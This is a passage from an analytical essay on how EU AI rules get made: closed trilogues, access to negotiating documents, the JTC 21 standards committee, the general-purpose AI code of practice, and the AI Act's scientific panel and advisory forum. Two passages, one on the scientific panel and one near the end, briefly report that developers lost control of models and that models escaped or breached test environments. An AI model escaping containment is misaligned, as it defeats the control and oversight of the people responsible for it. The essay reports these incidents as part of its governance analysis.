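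Elected members led these negotiations, so the fact that meetings are closed does not prove that staff are in charge. But members can send an assistant instead, and the meetings that coordinated the different asylum laws consisted mostly of staff. The study also covers only two sets of negotiations. When the larger groups distrusted the rapporteur, they made their deal outside the meetings.

In the other study, *In the Shadow of Public Opinion*, Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning (2019) argue that Parliament brings politics into trilogues by working with campaign groups and other organisations. They describe their evidence as preliminary. It comes from interviews with such organisations, which have some reason to emphasise their own role.

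They also observe that Parliament's negotiators defend a few points that the public recognises but are willing to concede to the Council technical details that are hard to explain. This fits several of the cases, and it means that negotiators can easily trade away an unfamiliar safeguard even if it affects many people. Parliament got a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, which the Council also wanted. But its requirement for zero-knowledge proofs in the identity wallet was reduced to an example in a recital, and most of its proposed duty on model developers was dropped.

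### The right to see negotiating documents

Since 2001, EU law has given the public a right to access the institutions' documents. Legislative documents are public in principle, but an institution can refuse access if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making and no overriding public interest justifies releasing them.

Emilio De Capitani, a retired Parliament official, tested this in 2015 by asking for the four-column documents from ongoing trilogues. Parliament released five in full but withheld parts of two others. In 2018 the General Court annulled the decision to withhold those parts. It held that trilogues are part of the legislative procedure, and that an institution refusing access must show a specific and reasonably foreseeable risk to its decision-making, not just a hypothetical one. In 2023 De Capitani won a similar case against the Council over documents from its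 working groups, according to Del Monte.

Neither ruling gives the public an unconditional right to these documents, and someone must still request them. An institution has 15 working days to answer a request and can extend that period. The compute threshold changed within eight days, so someone who requested the documents when the first draft appeared might not have received an answer until after the deal.

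The European Ombudsman had looked at the same problem in an inquiry that began in 2015. The Ombudsman found no maladministration but urged the institutions to publish trilogue dates, their own initial positions and summary agendas. The Ombudsman accepted that the four-column document could be published after the negotiations ended, when people can use it to reconstruct how a law came about but it is too late to change the text.

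In a separate and more critical inquiry into the Council, opened in 2017, the Ombudsman found maladministration because the Council did not systematically record each government's position and automatically restricted documents to internal use. In a 2023 case about the Digital Markets Act, the Ombudsman stressed that people must get access to documents in time to influence the law.

Practice has improved only partly. In April 2024 the three institutions launched a joint website, the EU Law Tracker, which shows what stage a law has reached. But Del Monte notes that documents remain scattered across databases and that a 2019 study found Parliament's negotiators did not always report back to their committee. In April 2026, eight years after the first De Capitani ruling, the Council still marked its table on the AI Act amendment for internal use, and the public could read it because it was leaked.

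The institutions argue that more openness would push discussions into even more informal settings, according to Encompass' *Trilogue reform displaced by covid*. There is some evidence for this. A member of Parliament's secretariat told Egendal that one never puts positions in the fourth column, because it is open to access requests. But this is also a reason to require better records, since a right of access is of little use if negotiators keep the important material out of the document.

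Outsiders without official access depend on their contacts. Brandsma and colleagues note that civil society organisations are frustrated at having to rely on informal networks. Governments sometimes rely on them too, asking people in Parliament or in interest groups what their own presidency is doing. A company or campaign group with a permanent office in Brussels has a clear advantage over a researcher who first hears of a clause when the law is published.

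### What made politicians step in

Organised industries with access to governments were the most effective at getting politicians to intervene. France, Germany and Italy nearly brought down the AI Act, partly to protect companies such as Mistral, and several governments argued for looser limits on behalf of carmakers. Small companies that build products on other firms' models had a lot to lose in 2026, but the presidency did not raise their access to those models as a political question with ambassadors.

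Politicians also got involved when people could easily picture the harm. They handled the ban on non-consensual sexual images themselves, and the Volkswagen scandal made the diesel test a public issue. A rejected job applicant usually cannot tell that the hiring software made a mistake. This may help explain why no politician has visibly intervened over the criteria for acceptable risk, even though those criteria could affect far more people than many of the points ambassadors debated.

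Politicians also keep more control when they can easily find the choice and understand it without specialist knowledge. The diesel factors and the transfer of machinery met both conditions, whereas the words "strictly necessary" in the rule on sensitive data were deep in a long table.

Leaks had a limited effect. The scientists who had seen the near-final text of the digital identity law got only a recital changed, and the full text of the AI Act leaked after the deal, 11 days before ambassadors approved it. A leak helps most when somebody can explain the problem quickly and politicians can still change one clause without giving up the rest.

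Political attention does not always lead to stricter rules. Many politicians wanted or accepted lenient rules in the disputes over general-purpose models and diesel cars. Commission officials, by contrast, closed the password loophole without visible pressure from politicians.

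## Where safety expertise can change the rules

An AI safety expert can try to influence an EU rule as early as the staff-level negotiations on the law or as late as its enforcement. More of the text can still be changed during the negotiations, but getting access then depends mostly on knowing the right people.

### Advising negotiators' staff

Technical meetings are closed to outsiders, so an expert has to work for one of the institutions or persuade someone who does. Giving advice takes little effort, but the adviser needs to know which draft is current and who is editing it. Advice given before the institutions reach a deal can influence whether a duty exists and whom it covers, but the text is almost fixed afterwards.

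The scientists who objected to the rules on browser certificates did so late and got only a recital changed. During the talks on the 2026 amendment, 35 organisations and researchers complained about who had been heard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, they said the proposal had been tested only in "Reality Checks" with a small and mostly industry-focused group. The next chance for safety experts to influence the rules is the October 2026 proposal on standardisation.

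### Joining a standards committee

Experts can join a national standards body, usually by paying a fee, and its committee can then appoint them to a JTC 21 working group (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023). In slides for a talk, the chair of JTC 21 counted more than 1,000 experts at national level (Hallensleben, 2025).

CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts or cover their travel. The November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen alone took four days. StandICT, an EU-funded programme, has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts on digital standards, according to the European Commission. That is an average of roughly €7,800 each, which might pay for travel and a few weeks of work but not for a permanent post. Because drafts are confidential, experts also cannot show a difficult clause to colleagues outside the committee.

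Each step leaves less to change:

- **Drafting:** Experts can propose any wording, but the working group needs unanimity, or at least consensus, before it passes a draft on.
- **Public enquiry:** The drafters can reject a comment, though they risk losing that country's vote.
- **Formal vote:** If the vote takes place at all, national bodies can suggest only minor edits.

These rules make it easier to keep a requirement out of a standard than to get one in. Pouget and colleagues note that a working group may drop very controversial material, even if the standard then no longer covers everything the Commission requested.

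Two safety organisations have done substantial work on the risk management standard. James Gealy of SaferAI, a non-profit, co-leads the project, according to the AI Standards Hub page *James Gealy*. Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab wrote a style guide for contributors to a planned annex, the "Risk Catalogue". ETUC reported in May 2024 that the annex would list sources of AI risk, the harm they could cause and possible countermeasures.

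The working group later set aside contributions to the catalogue to finish the main standard sooner. It planned to return to them in a separate project in 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Providers will therefore probably get a procedure for managing risks before they get a list of risks to look for.

The draft that Gealy co-leads also lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Gealy may not have argued for fixed limits, since Pouget and colleagues had considered numerical limits unlikely. Food safety experts can set a maximum lead content because they have long experience with similar products, but high-risk AI is too varied and too new for that. If a limit covered only one use, such as hiring, variety would no longer be a problem, but experts would still lack experience. The guide suggests that a standard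 could instead specify to whom a risk must be acceptable, or when a provider should consult other people.

### Contributing to a code of practice

Far more people could take part in drafting the code for general-purpose models than in JTC 21, but they had as little as two weeks to comment on a draft. The chairs, who included prominent safety researchers, had much more influence than the participants. Their rule on outside evaluators is one of the clearest results safety experts have achieved in EU AI rules.

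Now that the code is finished, experts can mainly influence how companies and the AI Office interpret it. For example, Commitment 8 requires providers to make clear who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses the four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. A company that expects questions from the AI Office has good reason to use the checklist, even though it does not change the code.

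### Answering Commission consultations

Anybody can answer a public consultation free of charge. The main burden is reading a legal draft and proposing better wording, often within about four weeks. Officials have usually settled the structure by then, so a respondent is more likely to add a safeguard than to change the whole approach. For example, the Future of Life Institute commented on the procedural rules for AI models and got declarations of interest but not public summaries of evaluations.

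In another consultation, open until 15 January 2027, the Commission is seeking comments on a template for assessing how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). From December 2027, certain organisations must make this assessment before they use such a system. If an expert gets a question added to the template, all of these organisations will have to answer it.

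Some consultations also include workshops, which are harder to get into. The AI Office held three online workshops on high-risk systems in December 2025. Registration had already closed when ETUC told its newsletter readers about them.

### Sitting on the scientific panel

The AI Act gives outside experts a formal role in enforcement through a scientific panel, which advises the AI Office mainly on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

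Members must be independent of companies that provide AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not work for such a company during their term or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The panel's secretariat publishes their names, CVs and declarations of interest.

Nationality quotas also apply. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one country. The European Commission lists 11 members from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum, so an American or British expert has little chance of joining until somebody leaves.

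The Commission reimburses travel, but it pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested and to which it has appointed them. Members can act on their own initiative, but without pay. With all 60 seats filled, they need the following support:

| What members want | Support needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing with outside stakeholders | 3 members | The panel's chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
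| Information from a model provider | The member leading the task, authorised by 20 members | The AI Office, which must give reasons for a refusal |
| An alert about a model | 31 members | The AI Office, which can act on the alert or close it |

The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, below the compute threshold, and panel members find that it is as good at planning cyberattacks as models above the threshold. If 31 of them vote for an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to process it once the office has all the information it needs. The office could ask the company for documents or test the model, and the Commission could place the model in the systemic-risk class.

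The Office could also close the alert and do nothing. The regulation does not expressly require the Office to give reasons for this, although it must give reasons when it refuses a request for information. The panel therefore cannot make the Commission respond to a danger, even after putting it on record.

Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, two months before gaining the power to fine model providers. The panel has since had at least one visible effect. After it held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment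 and what the companies had changed as a result.

### Joining the advisory forum

The advisory forum is larger and represents a wider range of interests. The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants in companies, universities and civil society. They serve for two years and are expected to attend meetings, join subgroups and write opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks. The forum can also advise on standardisation requests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*. Members could use this advisory role to ask the Commission to explain what "acceptable" risk means before a committee drafts the next standard.

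The forum started too late to influence several important texts. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later the Commission had not announced the members. In the *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, published by Statewatch, civil society groups and researchers complained to the AI Office that influencing the Act without a forum often required "established networks, institutional knowledge, and proximity to Brussels-based processes". They also needed a predictable timetable to find money and staff.

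The Commission appointed the forum's members in June 2026. ECNL, the non-profit that coordinated the letter, points out in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that the forum had missed the work on the high-risk guidelines and the 2026 amendment. ECNL also counted only 36 registered non-profit organisations among the 174 members.

The forum adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November, 14 months after applications closed. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members elected one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a rights group, and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company. They were still discussing what to work on, with AI companions and AI agents as possible topics.

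### Working inside the AI Office

Experts who join the AI Office get a salary and direct access to the drafting, but the Commission has to recruit them, and it normally hires EU citizens. Officials can still change a lot after politicians pass a law, because they write guidelines, review standards and decide what to do with the panel's alerts.

A review of the draft cybersecurity standard shows how much influence this can give them. In late 2025 the Commission found that the draft needed a series of improvements before it could give a presumption of conformity. ETUC's newsletter reports that the drafters responded with a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". To get the same result, an ordinary member of the working group would have had to persuade the other experts to start again.

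Officials still have to work within the law and the Commission's political priorities. Uuk summarises a New York Times report that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and the other commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen AI regulation. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Officials can interpret that exemption narrowly but cannot delete it.

### Testing the argument for sending more experts

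The case for putting more safety experts into this work has four premises:

1. People at the technical level decide much of what companies must do.
2. Few of those people are experts on AI safety.
3. An additional expert can change the text.
4. The changed text changes what companies do.

The first premise is well supported for standards, codes and Commission acts. It is weaker for laws, because politicians decide some of the most important points themselves.

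The need for more safety expertise depends on the body. Commission representatives told JTC 21 in November 2025 that its delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise, and its group working on data sets was asking for more contributions. But JTC 21's standards cover systems such as hiring software, so the committee needs people who understand bias and data quality as well as people who study dangerous capabilities. The scientific panel already has many safety researchers, including Bengio.

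The evidence for the third premise is good where experts control the text, as the chairs of the code did. It is weaker for consultations, because officials may have planned a change before anybody asked for it. In JTC 21, confidentiality makes individual influence almost impossible to measure. Gealy may have improved the risk standard considerably, but outsiders cannot compare the drafts to find out.

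The fourth premise is the hardest to test. The high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027, so the AI standards have had little time to affect products. The password restriction gave makers of radio equipment a strong reason to change their designs, but a similar restriction would put less pressure on most AI providers.

For general-purpose models, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic, which has signed the code, briefed the Commission in April 2026 on the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model it had decided not to release generally. The code probably helped, since signatories are expected to deal with such risks. But according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, the UK's AI Security Institute, which relies on companies' goodwill, published tests of the same model within six days. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed the code before their models escaped from test environments.

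Better wording of the rules will achieve little if nobody can verify compliance. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU insists the threat of large fines or bans makes the Act powerful enough, but that threat works only if officials can detect violations. In November 2026 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and two other groups warned EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on what companies report about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results.

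The argument holds only if all four premises are true of the same text. JTC 21 is short of experts, but one person can't easily add a requirement there, and the effects are at least a year away. The panel deals with urgent risks but already has plenty of safety researchers. On this evidence, an additional expert would probably matter most in the AI Office, which has few technical staff and can send back a weak standard or question a company.

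### Objections

Politicians can postpone or remove the rules that experts are working on. In the April 2026 dispute over product laws, Germany backed Parliament's centre-right, but the Social Democrats in its government had urged their MEPs the day before the trilogue to oppose any weakening of the Act. A better risk standard would not have settled that dispute, although machinery makers can still use the AI Act's standards for now. Safety groups can also lobby politicians directly, as The Future Society did with its letter, but small organisations may not have enough staff for both lobbying and technical drafting.

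Industry can send more people than safety groups can. Consensus rules prevent a majority from outvoting a safety expert, but they also let a few company experts hold up a clause until the others give up on it. Salaried employees can keep this up longer than someone on a grant of a few thousand euros. Safety groups can partly compensate by taking on drafting work, as SaferAI has done. Companies that signed the code also have a Signatory Taskforce, where they can discuss the safety chapter after outside participants' involvement has ended.

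Experts also disagree with each other. Before the risk management draft was ready, the working group had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. The chairs of the code and Hugging Face disagreed about which risks should be compulsory. Adding safety expertise therefore does not lead to one particular text. Too little disagreement can also be a problem. The University of Cambridge reports that five of the panel's 60 members, including the chair, are current or former members of one of its research centres. They may share assumptions that specialists from other fields would question.

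Safety experts are also unelected. An organisation that believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe has a political agenda, even if it earns nothing from the rules. The panel's independence requirement covers ties to AI providers but does not exclude people who work for campaign groups. They must, however, declare any interests that could reasonably seem to compromise them. Three of the nine experts who wrote the code's safety chapter, Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung, now sit on the panel, which advises on enforcing the duties behind that chapter. They know the text better than almost anyone, but may be slow to see faults in their own work.

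Keeping safety advocates out would leave the drafting of these texts to company experts, consultants and officials, who are not elected either. This justifies giving safety advocates a place, as long as their involvement is disclosed. Anyone can look up the interests of the scientific panel's members, and JTC 21 could publish the same information about the experts from SaferAI and Microsoft.
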